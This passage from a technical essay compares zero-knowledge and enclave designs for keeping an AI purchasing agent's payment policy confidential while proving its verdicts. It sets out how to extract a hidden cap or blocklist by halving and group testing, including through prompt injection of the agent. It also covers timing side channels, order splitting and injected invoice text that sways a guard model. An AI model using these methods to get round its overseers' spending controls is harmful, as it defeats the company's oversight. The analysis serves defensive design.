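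It is difficult to decide how exact the release should be. If it covers every detail of the transaction, a change in the network fee makes it useless, but the agent can change any details it leaves out after the person has approved the action. The commenter also wanted the system to record refusals, so that an agent could not test the policy without consequence by varying a payment until it passed.

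Developers of other standards have started to use the draft. The discussion of *ERC-8301*, a draft standard for running AI agents, reports an optional way to use the two drafts together, with tests.

### Three other designs

*The Aegis Protocol* (Adapala and Alugubelly, 2025) proposes a broader security system for agents, with three layers that prove policy compliance, handle agents' identities and encrypt their messages. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández built a small prototype of their authorization proof, and *AgentProof* (dvelton) includes a demonstration that runs in a web browser. The table compares them with ERC-8354.

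| Design | What it hides | What exists | What the developers measured | What is only proposed or missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERC-8354 (Fatonie and colleagues) | The policy | Contracts and a circuit for a list of permitted actions | 24 software tests, as of August | A general interpreter; use across several blockchains; a security audit |
| Aegis (Adapala and Alugubelly) | The agent's private data | A simulation | Simulated delays and attacks | A working system with real proofs |
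| Authorization prototype (Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández) | The agent's secret key, attributes and plan | A circuit with a fixed policy, and a server that checks its proofs | 352 ms to make a proof, 309 ms to check it; 805 bytes | Links to the circumstances of a request and to what the agent then does |
| AgentProof (dvelton) | The policy and the log of actions | A circuit and a browser demonstration | No timings reported | A secure setup; evidence that the agent used the policy |

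Aegis does not keep the policy secret. It compiles each policy into a circuit, and under its definition of security, the attacker has a description of that circuit. In Adapala and Alugubelly's example, an agent may log data only if its clearance, from 1 to 4, is at least as high as the data's classification. The circuit checks that clearance − classification ≥ 0, but both numbers are public, so a verifier could do the subtraction without a proof. The circuit also receives some private data about the agent, but none of the example's equations use that data.

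The performance figures for Aegis are not measurements either. Adapala and Alugubelly had trouble building one of the cryptographic libraries, so they simulated 1,000 agents instead. The simulation drew each proof time at random from a distribution chosen to match published benchmarks, with a median of e^1.025, or about 2.79 seconds. The median in the results, also 2.79 seconds, therefore only reflects that choice. None of the 20,000 simulated attacks succeeded, but this is very weak evidence of security because the attackers never adapted and the simulation used no real proofs.

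The authorization prototype makes real proofs. The times in the table are averages over 20 runs on a desktop computer and include starting the software for each run, so a server that was already running would be faster. The prototype's circuit is tiny, with 531 equations, and has the policy built in, so a new rule requires a new circuit. The public input does not yet include a policy identifier, although the full design calls for one.

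Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández say the prototype ties each proof to a plan through the plan's SHA-256 hash. Computing one SHA-256 hash in a circuit usually takes tens of thousands of equations. The prototype's circuit has only 531, so it almost certainly receives the hash from outside instead of computing it. If so, the proof does not show that the hash came from the plan that was checked, and the agent could get a harmless plan approved under a different plan's hash. The software around the circuit would have to prevent this.

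The prototype handles replays much as ERC-8354 does. Each proof includes a single-use number and a time, and the server enforces the time limits and keeps a list of the numbers it has already received. The number has to be part of the proof's public input, because otherwise an attacker could attach a new number to an old proof. Someone who took over the server could erase the list, ignore the times and reuse old proofs indefinitely, but they could not change which agent a proof named.

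Of the three, AgentProof comes closest to meeting the purchasing company's needs because it keeps the policy private. The verifier sees only a commitment to the policy, a hash of the agent's action log, and whether the log complied. In the browser demonstration, users can edit the policy and generate a new proof, so the circuit seems to be a small interpreter that takes the policy as data.

However, AgentProof checks the log after the agent has acted, so it cannot stop a payment. The hash shows that nobody changed the log afterwards, but not that the log was complete. If the company left out a $3,100 payment, the remaining payments could still produce a valid proof of compliance. dvelton also warns that the Groth16 setup is only for testing and is not secure enough for real use.

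## How much of the policy can be learned from the verdicts?

A zero-knowledge proof hides everything except the statement it proves, and the verdict is part of that statement. One verdict reveals very little about the policy, but anyone who can get the agent to propose payments can collect many verdicts and choose the payments so that each verdict reveals as much as possible.

In the purchasing example, a supplier can learn about the policy by quoting a price and seeing whether the payment arrives. An attacker who controls the agent, for instance through prompt injection, can learn about it much more easily. They can ask the policy engine about any payment without making it, because an unused verdict expires.

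The proofs help the attacker by showing that each verdict follows from the committed rules, rather than from a mistake or an arbitrary decision. In ERC-8354, a proved verdict also carries the policy root, so the attacker can tell which verdicts came from the same version of the policy.

### Finding the cap

Suppose the attacker knows only that the cap is a whole number of dollars from 0 to 9,999. The quickest method is to propose a payment in the middle of the remaining range each time:

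| Proposed payment | Verdict | Caps still possible |
|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | Deny | $0 to $4,999 |
| $2,500 | Allow | $2,500 to $4,999 |
| $3,750 | Deny | $2,500 to $3,749 |
| $3,125 | Deny | $2,500 to $3,124 |

A seller needs at most 14 answers to find the exact cap, because 14 halvings can distinguish 2^14 = 16,384 possibilities and there are only 10,000. Splitting an order takes less precision. Seven answers narrow the cap to a range of about $80, and if the seller guesses that the cap is a multiple of $500, five are enough to find it.

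Someone who can choose the payments needs far fewer verdicts to learn a threshold. *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2018) compares halving with learning a threshold from random examples. Locating the threshold to within 1% of the examples takes about seven answers with halving and on the order of hundreds with random examples.

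Someone who only watches a public blockchain is further limited, because refused payments never appear there. The largest payment so far gives a minimum for the cap but no maximum. That minimum can still be close to the cap. If 100 payments were spread evenly at random between zero and the cap, the largest would on average be about 1% below the cap.

### Finding the blocklist

A supplier can find out whether it is on the blocklist by sending a $10 bill. If the engine refuses to pay such a small amount, it is almost certainly because of the blocklist rather than the cap. The circuit combines both rules into one verdict, which hides the reason for a single refusal, but the supplier can usually discover it by sending a second, smaller bill.

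The complete list is much harder to get. There are about 2^332 ways to choose 40 suppliers from 5,000, and an allow-or-deny answer can at best halve the possibilities, so no method can guarantee success with fewer than 333 answers. An attacker with fewer answers could still guess, but Aldridge, Johnson and Scarlett (2019) show in *Group Testing* that the chance of naming the whole list correctly after *T* answers is at most 2^*T* divided by the number of possible lists. After 300 answers, that is less than one in four billion. The bound applies only to the complete list, and half of it may be enough for an attacker.

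Testing suppliers one at a time takes up to 5,000 answers. An attacker can get by with far fewer if one action can pay many suppliers and the engine refuses the whole batch when any of them is blocked. This is the group testing problem, which Robert Dorfman introduced in 1943 as a way to screen US conscripts for syphilis. He proposed testing a mixture of blood samples from many conscripts, since a negative result would clear the whole group.

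For the blocklist, the methods that Aldridge and colleagues describe would need roughly these numbers of answers:

| Method | Answers needed |
|---|---|
| Test each supplier separately | Up to 5,000 |
| Test groups of about 11, then every member of each refused group | About 890 |
| Test everyone, and keep halving a refused group until one blocked supplier is left; repeat for the rest | About 560 |
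| Do the same within 40 groups of 125 | At most 360 |
| Minimum for any method | 333 |

The company can rule out everything but the first method by requiring a separate payment for each supplier. That costs an honest agent little.

### Which policies are hard to learn?

Learning theorists have studied this kind of questioning since the 1980s. In *Queries and Concept Learning*, Angluin (1988) considers a learner who tries to identify an unknown set by asking questions. In a membership query, the learner asks whether a particular item belongs to the set. A verdict is the answer to a membership query about the set of permitted payments.

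The number of queries a learner needs depends on how many possibilities each answer eliminates. The cap takes few queries to learn because each answer can eliminate half of the remaining possibilities. If the list contained only one of 5,000 suppliers, a learner who had to test suppliers one at a time might need 4,999 queries, because each wrong guess eliminates only one possibility.

Choosing questions at random barely reduces the minimum number needed. Abasi, Bshouty and Mazzawi (2014) prove in *On Exact Learning Monotone DNF from Membership Queries* that a learner who always succeeds needs at least log₂ *N* membership queries to identify one of *N* possible rules. A learner who makes random choices and succeeds at least three-quarters of the time can use at most one fewer query.

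The rules they study closely resemble a fraud policy. Such a policy might list several combinations of warning signs, such as "new supplier and foreign account" or "weekend, round amount and no order number", and refuse any payment that shows every sign in at least one of them. The attacker starts with a refused payment that shows many signs and removes one. If the engine still refuses the payment, the attacker leaves that sign out; otherwise, the attacker puts it back. Repeating this for each sign leaves one complete combination. Removing signs in groups is faster, so finding a combination of *r* signs among *n* takes on the order of *r* log(*n*/*r*) verdicts.

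Finding the next combination is harder. The attacker needs a payment that lacks at least one sign from every combination it already knows but still has every sign in the unknown one, and it doesn't know which signs it can safely remove. With four known combinations of three signs each, there may be 3^4 = 81 ways to choose one sign to remove from each. A policy made of many unusual combinations is therefore much harder to learn by probing than a spending cap.

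The same theory applies to model extraction, which means copying a machine-learning model through its public interface. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016) describes extraction as a type of learning with membership queries. Chandrasekaran and colleagues used results from learning theory to build attacks, and copied most of the simple linear classifiers they tested with about $0.09 worth of queries at Amazon's prices. In *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-Engineering Attack* (2025), Yao, Xia and colleagues approximated several commercial guardrails from their responses.

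### Reason codes

An allow-or-deny answer carries at most one bit. ERC-8354 has three refusal codes, so there are four possible answers, and each can carry up to two bits. That would halve the theoretical minimum number of answers needed to learn the blocklist, to 167.

The bigger problem is that a single code can reveal part of the policy. Suppose the company writes its cap as a permission ("allow payments up to $2,500") and its blocklist as a prohibition. An unlisted supplier who bills $3,100 gets "no rule allowed this", while a blocked supplier gets "a rule refused this". The blocked supplier can then tell from one refusal that it is blocked, without sending the $10 bill. A code meaning that the engine could not evaluate the policy might also reveal which facts the policy uses, for example if it appears whenever a payment lacks a country.

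The company can keep the codes and still hide most of this by writing every rule as a prohibition and allowing everything else. Ordinary refusals would then all have the same code, but any case the company forgot to prohibit would be allowed.

### How long the proof takes

In *Confidential Agent Policy Verdicts*, their first public discussion of the draft, Fatonie, Firdani and Muhammad point out that an interpreter can apply every rule correctly and still be "leaky", because its outputs or error behaviour might differ depending on which rule decided the case. They were least confident about the time taken to generate the proof, which the proof itself does not cover.

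In some real systems, the time needed to make a proof has leaked information about secret inputs. Tramèr, Boneh and Paterson (2020) found in *Remote Side-Channel Attacks on Anonymous Transactions* that proving time in Zcash, a cryptocurrency that can hide payment amounts, depended on the secret amount. Zellic's *Timing side channel in Groth16 proof generation*, part of a security audit of the Penumbra blockchain, reports that proving time differed by about 6 milliseconds in 340 depending on whether the secret amount was zero. Zellic rated the finding as informational and an attack as unlikely, which seems fair for such a small difference.

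A policy engine's response time could easily leak more than the verdict does. If the software stops at the first broken rule, a blocked supplier may be refused faster than a supplier whose price is too high. The company can hide this difference by sending every answer after the same delay, as long as the delay is longer than the slowest proof, but then every honest payment takes that long too.

In some proof systems, the statement being proved also reveals the amount of computation. *Cheesecloth* (2023) describes one type of system that discloses a limit on the length of the program's run, another that discloses a limit on the number of times each loop repeats, and a third that discloses every instruction the program executed. A limit on the loop that searches the blocklist could reveal roughly how long the list is. Padding the computation to a fixed size prevents this, but short policies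 then take as much computation to prove as long ones.

An attacker whose software runs on the same computer as the prover can learn more. *ZKCache* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied proofs about secret neural networks. The attack program filled parts of the processor's cache, a small, fast memory, and then timed reading its own data back. A slow read meant the prover had probably used that part of the cache. From these patterns, the attack identified 98.6% of the networks' operation types and, in 83.3% of trials, recovered the exact layout of one complex network. It did not recover the weights, because the memory pattern depended on the network's structure and not on the weights' values.

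If the same holds for policies, the attack would reveal the number and types of rules before the $2,500. A fixed interpreter that makes the same comparisons for every policy should leak less. Deng and colleagues' defence similarly makes different parts of a network look alike, and it added 53% to the running time.

Careless arithmetic code can leak numbers too. Mukherjee, Rechberger and Schofnegger (2024), in *Cache Timing Leakages in Zero-Knowledge Protocols*, found potential timing leaks in several libraries used to implement Poseidon, the hash that ERC-8354 uses for the policy commitment. Their fixes did not necessarily make the code much slower. A company that runs its policy engine on its own computers is largely safe from attacks through a shared cache, but one that rents part of a cloud server is more exposed.

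### When the policy changes

Each policy update under ERC-8354 is a public event with a version number and a time. The event doesn't show what changed, but its timing can be a clue. If the company argues with a supplier on Monday and updates its policy on Tuesday, the supplier can guess that the argument prompted the update.

The company could hide when its rules change by publishing a new commitment on a fixed schedule, such as every Friday, with a new salt each time. Outsiders then couldn't tell whether any rule had changed. An urgent change, such as blocking payments to a suspected fraudster, would still stand out if the company published it early. If the company waited until Friday, the agent could keep paying the suspect in the meantime.

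### Guessing the policy without asking

If the company publishes its policy hash without a salt, an attacker can test guesses at the policy against the hash, without using the verdicts. Angluin calls such a guess a restricted equivalence query, in which the learner submits a complete guess and learns only whether it is right. This is usually a poor way to learn, because each wrong guess rules out only one possibility. But with an unsalted hash, the attacker can test guesses on its own computer, as fast as its hardware allows, without the company finding out.

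A policy can be long and still be easy to guess. If many companies use the same template with 20 settings, and each setting has four common values, there are 4^20, or about a trillion, likely policies. A computer that tested ten million a second could try them all in about 30 hours.

An attacker can also use verdicts to narrow its guesses. If it knows the cap, 38 of the 40 blocked suppliers, and how the company formats the policy, it has only about 12 million possible pairs to hash to find the last two suppliers.

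ERC-8354 is unusual in requiring an unblinded commitment, which is a hash of the ruleset made without a separate secret key. Fatonie and colleagues want an auditor who receives the ruleset to be able to hash it and compare the result with the commitment. They consider most rulesets too varied to guess, and require a random salt for the rest.

An auditor could still check a blinded commitment if the company supplied the key along with the ruleset. This weakens the paper's argument that blinding would make the commitment uncheckable even for someone who has the ruleset. Under its own salting rule, the auditor already needs the salt, which does the same job as a key. In practice, the salt is part of the same document as the ruleset, which is convenient and makes it harder to lose.

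The salting rule also relies on each company to judge whether outsiders could guess its policy, and a company that uses a popular template may get this wrong. Since a salt is only a few dozen bytes, it makes sense to always use one. Each version of the policy needs a new salt, because an auditor who has seen an old version knows its salt and could use it to guess the changes in the next.

### Which countermeasures are worth their cost?

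Limiting the number of questions protects the blocklist much better than it protects the cap. If all 10,000 possible caps are equally likely, an attacker with five answers has at most a 0.32% chance of naming the exact cap, but can narrow it to a range of about $310. Even with 300 answers, an attacker can't realistically name the whole blocklist. An honest agent that negotiates prices could easily use five answers in a morning, so a limit strict enough to hide the cap would interfere with its work.

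The policy engine has to do the counting, because refusals never reach the guard on the blockchain. It also has to prove its refusals when it can, because if it stops answering, the seller can't tell whether the agent reached a limit or the company made an exception.

A limit on verdicts per agent does little to stop an attacker who can invent new agents. Without ERC-8354's optional registry check, a verdict can contain an agent number that no registry issued. The company could tie the limit to a verified business instead, but real suppliers can still cooperate, and 14 of them can find the price cap by quoting one price each.

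Removing reason codes and confidence scores from the verdicts slows an attacker down. According to *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (2017), attacks that didn't solve equations from a model's scores needed up to 100 times as many queries as those that did, but still extracted more than 99% of the targets. An attacker can find the cap by repeated halving with only allow or deny verdicts.

Rounding doesn't help either. If the engine rounds each payment up to the next $500 before checking it, the attacker learns the effective cap to the nearest $500, which is the only cap that matters to a seller. Meanwhile, an honest agent that is refused without a reason can't tell whether to look for a lower price, choose another supplier or ask a person for approval.

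Suppose the engine adds random noise to its verdicts, so that one in ten is wrong. The attacker can still find the cap about 99% of the time by proposing each of the 14 amounts nine times and taking the majority verdict, which requires 126 answers. Chandrasekaran and colleagues prove that repetition overcomes any such noise as long as the error rate stays below one-half for every question. In their tests, noise raised the cost of copying a linear classifier from $0.09 to $3.65.

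They also tested a defence whose error rate depends on the question. It did better against attackers who choose their questions, but an older method that learns from ordinary examples defeated it. They conclude that there is "no free lunch" and that preventing extraction may require less accurate answers.

Adding wrong answers to a spending policy's verdicts would let one forbidden payment in ten go through. The company could add only false refusals, but then a single approval would show that an amount is allowed, and about three attempts per amount would be enough to tell whether it is.

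Noise also weakens what the proof can show. The random choice has to be part of the committed policy, or the verdict won't match the policy. If the noise causes only false refusals, an approval still proves that the payment met the rules, but a refusal proves only that the payment broke a rule or was refused at random. To be sure that a random refusal was really random, the seller has to generate the randomness jointly with the company, as in the method by Canetti and colleagues.

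The company could move the cap at random every week, so that old verdicts no longer reveal the current figure. But if the cap always stayed between $2,300 and $2,700, a seller could safely split orders into payments of $2,250 without knowing exactly where it was. A wider range would hide more, but honest agents would find that a payment allowed last week fails this week.

The working code for ERC-8354 also limits how often a company can change its rules in practice. It keeps only the last eight replaced roots, so if a company updates its rules more than eight times within its grace period, valid verdicts will fail before that period ends. Frequent changes also make the commitment constrain the company less.

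For the cap, it may be more useful to make the secret less valuable. If the company also limited the total it paid each supplier per month, a seller could still work out both limits from the verdicts but could no longer get around them by splitting an order.

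## What if the policy is written in ordinary language?

The purchasing policy was easy to turn into a circuit because both of its rules were already exact, but most company policies are written in prose. A typical one might read: "No purchase may exceed $2,500 without a manager's approval, except in an emergency." A circuit cannot evaluate "purchase" or "emergency" until someone defines them in terms of data.

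The company could translate the policy into exact rules in advance and prove that each verdict follows from them. Alternatively, it could give the policy to a language model that acts as the guardrail, and either prove that the model's calculation was done correctly or run the model in a trusted execution environment.

| Method | What the evidence shows | What the seller still has to trust | Main cost |
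|---|---|---|---|
| Translate the prose into rules | The committed rules give this verdict | The translation, and whatever turns a payment into data | Hours of checking for each policy |
| Prove the model's calculation | This model gives this verdict on the committed text | The model's judgement | Heavy computation for each verdict |
| Use a trusted execution environment | A known program produced this verdict | The model's judgement, the hardware and its maker | A slower and more expensive server |

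### Translating prose into logic

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a guardrail called Automated Reasoning checks (ARc) that uses language models to do the translation. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless, Buliani and colleagues, 2025) describes it. The details and figures here come from a later version of that paper, by An, Bayless and colleagues. ARc checks a chatbot's answers about a policy, not an agent's actions, but both tasks require the same kind of translation.

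ARc first splits the policy into passages. A language model turns each passage into variables and rules in SMT-LIB, a standard language for logic and arithmetic. Software then merges variables that seem to mean the same thing, since two passages may use different words for the same fee. A person can read the rules in simplified English, correct them and test them with questions.

When the chatbot answers a question, three language models separately translate the exchange into premises and a conclusion. An SMT solver, a program that checks whether a set of conditions can all be true at once, compares these with the rules. The answer is valid if the conclusion must be true given the rules and premises. If the conclusion could be true or false depending on facts nobody mentioned, ARc labels the answer "satisfiable" and does not approve it. By default, ARc also withholds approval unless all three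 translations agree.

An and colleagues illustrate this with a park that charges $50, with 25% off in the low season. Seniors get a further 40% off but pay a $10 processing fee, and there is a 10% tax. A senior with $35.40 asks whether that is enough for a low-season visit. The obvious calculation gives $35.75, so the chatbot answers no. But the park also sells credits that cost 60 cents and are worth a dollar each at the gate. Using them reduces the senior discount to 25%, but with 15 credits the total still falls to $35.34. The solver found this case, while two language models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.1, wrongly accepted the chatbot's answer.

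ARc's headline result is "soundness" above 99%. In this paper, soundness means the share of all decisions that were not wrong approvals, so a guardrail that never approved anything would score 100%. An and colleagues tested 563 answers three times each, for a total of 1,689 decisions. Only 179 of these were approvals, and 10 of those, or about one in 18, were wrong. Soundness was therefore 99.4%, but ARc approved only 14.9% of the answers it should have approved.

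A purchasing agent that could make only 15% of its legitimate payments would be useless. Payments should be easier to translate than chatbot answers, because payment software usually already stores the amount and the supplier in separate fields. An and colleagues also argue that the chatbot can revise a refused answer. On policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision raised the share of approved answers from 9% to 46%.

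However, ARc's feedback includes the relevant rules, or examples of when the answer would be right and wrong, so a company with a confidential policy could not pass that feedback to its agent.

The first translation of the policy usually needs human correction. An and colleagues spent several person-hours correcting the translation of Ryanair's refund policy. ARc then approved 45.5% of the correct answers in their test, up from 25%, and its wrong approvals fell from two to none. But the test had only 18 incorrect answers, and the researchers had used about two-thirds of the test cases while making corrections, so the absence of wrong approvals is weak evidence that the corrected rules had no errors left.

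Some of the problems were in the original policy. Passengers may be entitled to a refund if their departure is delayed by at least five hours, but the policy does not specify whether this applies to those who travelled anyway. The automatic translation also missed exceptions. An early sentence in the policy denies refunds to anyone who did not travel on a flight that operated, while a later one grants them to people who were denied boarding. The translation turned both into unconditional rules, so they contradicted each other.

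### The proof starts after the translation

Suppose the company translates "no purchase may exceed $2,500" into a rule that each payment must be at most $2,500, and commits to that rule. Its agent then pays for a $4,800 order in two payments of $2,400. Both payments get valid proofs because they follow the committed rule, but whoever wrote the original sentence would probably say that the agent broke the policy.

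Any proof over a translated policy has this limitation. Accordingly, dvelton writes on the AgentProof project page that the system proves compliance with "compiled policy rules". *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google and several universities and companies, calls it an open research problem to check that a policy captures what people intended.

Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, measured how often such translations go wrong. Their system, also called NOMOS, turns a written policy into a gate that allows or blocks an agent's tool calls, such as changing a booking. It works in four passes:

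1. Ordinary code splits the policy into clauses.
2. A language model proposes rules for each clause, using conditions from a fixed list. It does this five times.
3. Ordinary code compares the proposed rules with the descriptions of the agent's tools. It repairs or rejects the defective ones and keeps those that appear in a majority of the five runs.
4. Ordinary code saves each surviving rule with the sentence it came from.

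Yu and colleagues used the airline and retail policies from τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. In the third pass, the code found structural defects in 37% of 79 proposed airline rules and 13% of 53 retail rules. For example, the model turned an instruction to authenticate customers at the start of a conversation into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the two tools the agent needed to authenticate them. In a separate test without these checks, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could not have worked.

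The finished gates reduced the share of state-changing actions that broke the policy from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the retailer, as measured against a separate set of handwritten rules. If a customer's single "yes" can cover several changes, the airline's share fell from 36.8% to 2.6% instead.

But the structural checks only establish that a rule can work, and a working rule can still mean something different from the sentence it came from. Yu and colleagues found three kinds of error that the checks missed:

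- **A rule that covers too much.** "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" became a rule that also blocked cabin upgrades, which the policy allows. The handwritten rules contained the same mistake, so comparing the two sets did not reveal it.
- **A rule that reverses the meaning.** In a telecom policy, an instruction to check that a bill is overdue before requesting payment became a ban on requesting payment while a bill is overdue. Replaying old conversations exposed the error, because the rule would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful ones.
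- **A missing rule.** Of the 40 violations that remained in the retail test, 21 broke two clauses that the system had never translated. Nothing warned the researchers that these clauses were missing.

A company could commit to any of these faulty rule sets and produce valid proofs. A missing rule is probably the hardest error to notice, because every rule that is present may be correct.

*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett) proposes an automatic check. A language model translates a sentence into logic, then back into prose, then into logic again. If a solver finds that the two logical versions differ, at least one of the translations is wrong.

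Agreement between the versions is weaker evidence. If the model first turns "no purchase may exceed $2,500" into a limit on each payment, the prose it produces from that rule will also refer to payments. The second logical version will match the first, even though both have lost the original meaning. The company would be more likely to notice the problem by reading the compiled rules and replaying old payments.

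Once the rules are correct, NOMOS can apply them in about three microseconds per decision, without a language model. Its rules are data chosen from a fixed list of conditions, much like the slots in the interpreter described earlier. A zero-knowledge proof over such rules should therefore be practical, although Yu and colleagues did not build one.

NOMOS's refusals quote the policy sentence behind the rule that blocked a call, so the company would have to remove these explanations to keep its policy private. In the airline tests, the gate raised task success on single attempts from 39% to 48%, but the agent could use the explanations to find another way to finish the task. The gain might be smaller without them.

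### ICME Preflight

Preflight, a product from the start-up ICME Labs, combines this kind of translation with a zero-knowledge proof. In the launch post on Product Hunt, the maker says that ICME built it on ARc's method. The maker also says that the policy stays private, that checking a proof takes under a second and that each guardrail check costs $0.10. According to Drio's *icme-preflight MCP server*, a listing of the product's tools, customers write their rules in plain English. Preflight compiles these into SMT-LIB and returns test scenarios for the customer to review.

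An SMT solver then gives what Wyatt Benno, ICME's technical founder, calls "a definitive yes or no" in *Pre Flight*. The launch post also claims protection in over 99.9% of edge cases, but it does not define an edge case, and ARc's main published test does not support a figure that high.

The solver can give a definite answer that is wrong about the payment if the facts it receives are wrong. According to PolicyLayer's *check_action*, another listing, Preflight returns the verdict with "extracted values" and a proof that it performed the check. If the agent describes its action in a sentence, some program has to extract the amount and supplier from it. ARc uses language models for this, and Preflight may do so too.

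Suppose the agent proposes to "pay invoice 88 in two instalments of $2,400", and the program extracts an amount of $2,400. The solver correctly finds that 2,400 is less than 2,500, and the proof is valid, even though the invoice totals $4,800. The company can reduce this risk by taking the amount directly from the payment software.

A missing value could cause a different error. Preflight allows an action if the solver finds it satisfiable, meaning that the rules and the extracted values can all be true together. If the program fails to extract an amount, the solver can use a value such as $10 and find no conflict. Preflight would then approve the payment, unless it separately refuses actions with missing values. ARc is more cautious because it does not approve a conclusion that is merely satisfiable.

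The policy is also hidden only from the people who check the proofs. ICME compiles the plain-English rules on its own service, so the company has to trust ICME with the text.

### Proving the language model's own calculation

The company can avoid translation by committing to the policy's original text and having a second language model, called a guard model, apply it. The seller receives a proof of the statement

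"I know a text *t* that matches *C*, and model *M*, given *t* and payment *a*, answers 'allow'."

To prove this, the prover has to express the model's calculation as equations. Language models work with decimals, so the prover first rounds them to whole numbers on a fixed scale. Most of the calculation is matrix multiplication, which suits a finite field well because it only involves multiplying and adding numbers. The verifier can check these multiplications without repeating them, by treating the matrices as polynomials and comparing the two sides of an equation at a random point. Two different polynomials have the same value at very few points, so a wrong result is unlikely to pass.

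Functions such as softmax are harder because additions and multiplications cannot express them exactly. *Jolt Atlas* (Benno, Centelles and colleagues, 2026) uses lookup tables instead. The prover shows that each input-output pair appears in a table of correct results. A full table for two 64-bit inputs would need 2^128 entries, so the system splits the inputs into small pieces and uses a much smaller table for each. A further step hides the numbers that the proof would otherwise reveal.

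Jolt Atlas took 14 seconds to prove a run of nanoGPT, a tiny language model with about 250,000 parameters, on a laptop with 16 GB of memory. Checking the proof took half a second. The developers of ezkl, an older system, reported 237 seconds for the same model, plus more than 400 seconds of preparation, possibly on different hardware. For GPT-2, a 2019 model with 125 million parameters, Jolt Atlas took about 38 seconds.

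Companies use much larger models as guardrails. The guard models in the SafePyramid benchmark, discussed below, have between 8 and 120 billion parameters, or 64 to 960 times as many as GPT-2. If proving time grew in proportion to size, proving the smallest would take about 40 minutes on the same laptop. The actual time may be shorter, because GPT-2 is 500 times the size of nanoGPT but took less than three times as long to prove. A data centre could also prove larger models than a laptop can.

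But a guard model has to process much more text than GPT-2 can. The simplest SafePyramid cases average 1,600 tokens and the hardest 4,300, while GPT-2 can process only 1,024. Many modern models also write long reasoning before they answer, and the proof has to cover every token of it. For now, this method is much more plausible for a small, specialized guard model than for a leading general-purpose one.

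The proof may also cover a slightly different model from the one the company tested. To keep its tables small, Jolt Atlas divides the inputs to some functions by 4 without correcting for it. For example, tanh turns 1 into 0.76, but 0.25 into only 0.24. Benno and colleagues consider the effect on a whole network minor, because most inputs are so large that the function gives nearly the same result either way. They measured differences of less than 55 units, where 128 units represent 1. Such differences could still change a borderline verdict, so the company should test the altered model's accuracy.

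Language models usually choose each token partly at random, so a company could cheat by running the guard model repeatedly until it got the verdict it wanted and then proving only that run. To prevent this, the proof has to show that the model picked the most likely token every time or used random numbers that the seller helped to generate.

A supplier might also write "the finance director has already approved this" on an invoice. If this text causes the guard model to allow a $3,100 payment, the proof will still be valid, because the model did output "allow". The text would not affect a compiled rule that checks only the amount.

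### Running the guardrail in a trusted execution environment

With a trusted execution environment, the hardware vouches for the program, so nobody has to turn the model's calculation into equations. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, use this to catch developers who advertise a guardrail but do not run it. Their system works as follows:

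1. The developer loads a public program that contains the guardrail into the trusted execution environment, also called an enclave. The hardware records a hash of the program.
2. The developer then loads the private agent as secret input. The public program passes the agent's inputs and outputs through the guardrail.
3. For each response, the enclave platform signs a document that contains the program's hash and a hash of the user's message and the response.
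4. The user calculates the same hashes from the public program and the conversation, and checks them and the signature.

In tests on AWS's Nitro Enclaves, the guardrail and the agent took 25–38% longer than on an ordinary server. With a content filter called Llama Guard 3, for example, each check took 0.55 seconds instead of 0.42. Signing the document added about a tenth of a second, and verifying it took 5 milliseconds. The server cost 18.5 times as much, but the price rose only from about one cent an hour to 19 cents.

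These figures do not cover running a language model inside the enclave. Llama Guard 3 and GPT-5.1, the model behind the agent, both ran on outside services. The signed document shows that the program called those services, but the user has to trust their answers. Running an 8-billion-parameter guard model in the enclave would need more powerful hardware.

Jin and colleagues keep the agent private and the guardrail public, but the purchasing company wants to hide the guardrail's policy. Their scheme could probably be adapted so that the public program contains the guard model and instructions for applying a policy, while the company loads the policy text as the secret input. They have not tested this arrangement, and it would need at least two changes.

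First, the signed document would have to include the policy's commitment, which the public program could compute by hashing the policy and its salt each time it runs. Otherwise the company could swap policies unnoticed, because the hardware's hash covers the public program but not the secret policy it takes as input.

Second, the guard model would have to run inside the enclave or another that the company trusts. If the program sent the policy to an ordinary outside service, that service's operator could read it.

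Even with these changes, both the policy's secrecy and honest verdicts would depend on the enclave. Jin and colleagues trust AWS to record the program's hash correctly and protect the signing keys. Someone who obtained a signing key could forge a document for any verdict, and someone who could read the enclave's memory could copy the policy. In simulated attacks, Jin and colleagues changed the guardrail's code, the signed document or the response, and the verifier detected every change. This shows that the checks work as designed, but the attacks did not test the hardware's security.

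A company can also combine an enclave with a zero-knowledge proof. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Pay with confidence* (2026) describes a payment system from Solv Labs that uses Preflight to prove the policy check and a Nitro Enclave to sign a record of what the system executed. This provides separate evidence of what the policy permitted and what the system did, but it does not make the rules more accurate.

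Jin and colleagues warn against advertising their system as "proof of safety". On a standard set of chatbot conversations, Llama Guard 3 caught only 54% of the unsafe content, and 41% of what it flagged was safe. A dishonest developer could also study the public guardrail and find ways around it, while still presenting valid evidence that it ran. Keeping the policy secret would make this harder for outsiders, but not for the company that wrote it.

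### How often do models apply a written policy correctly?

*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can find every rule that a conversation breaks. Its benchmark has 1,000 conversations, each with three versions of a policy. The simplest has about 16 independent rules. The second adds exceptions and conditions, for an average of 29 rules, and the third has about 33 rules written in invented terms. The table shows how often each model identified exactly the right set of broken rules.

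| Model | Independent rules | Exceptions and conditions | Invented terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy at once | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B, whole policy at once | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |
| DynaGuard-8B, one rule at a time | 6.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

GPT-5.5 had the best overall score when given the whole policy, and the other two are specialized guard models. A proof that any of these models ran would be valid whether the model's answer was right or wrong.

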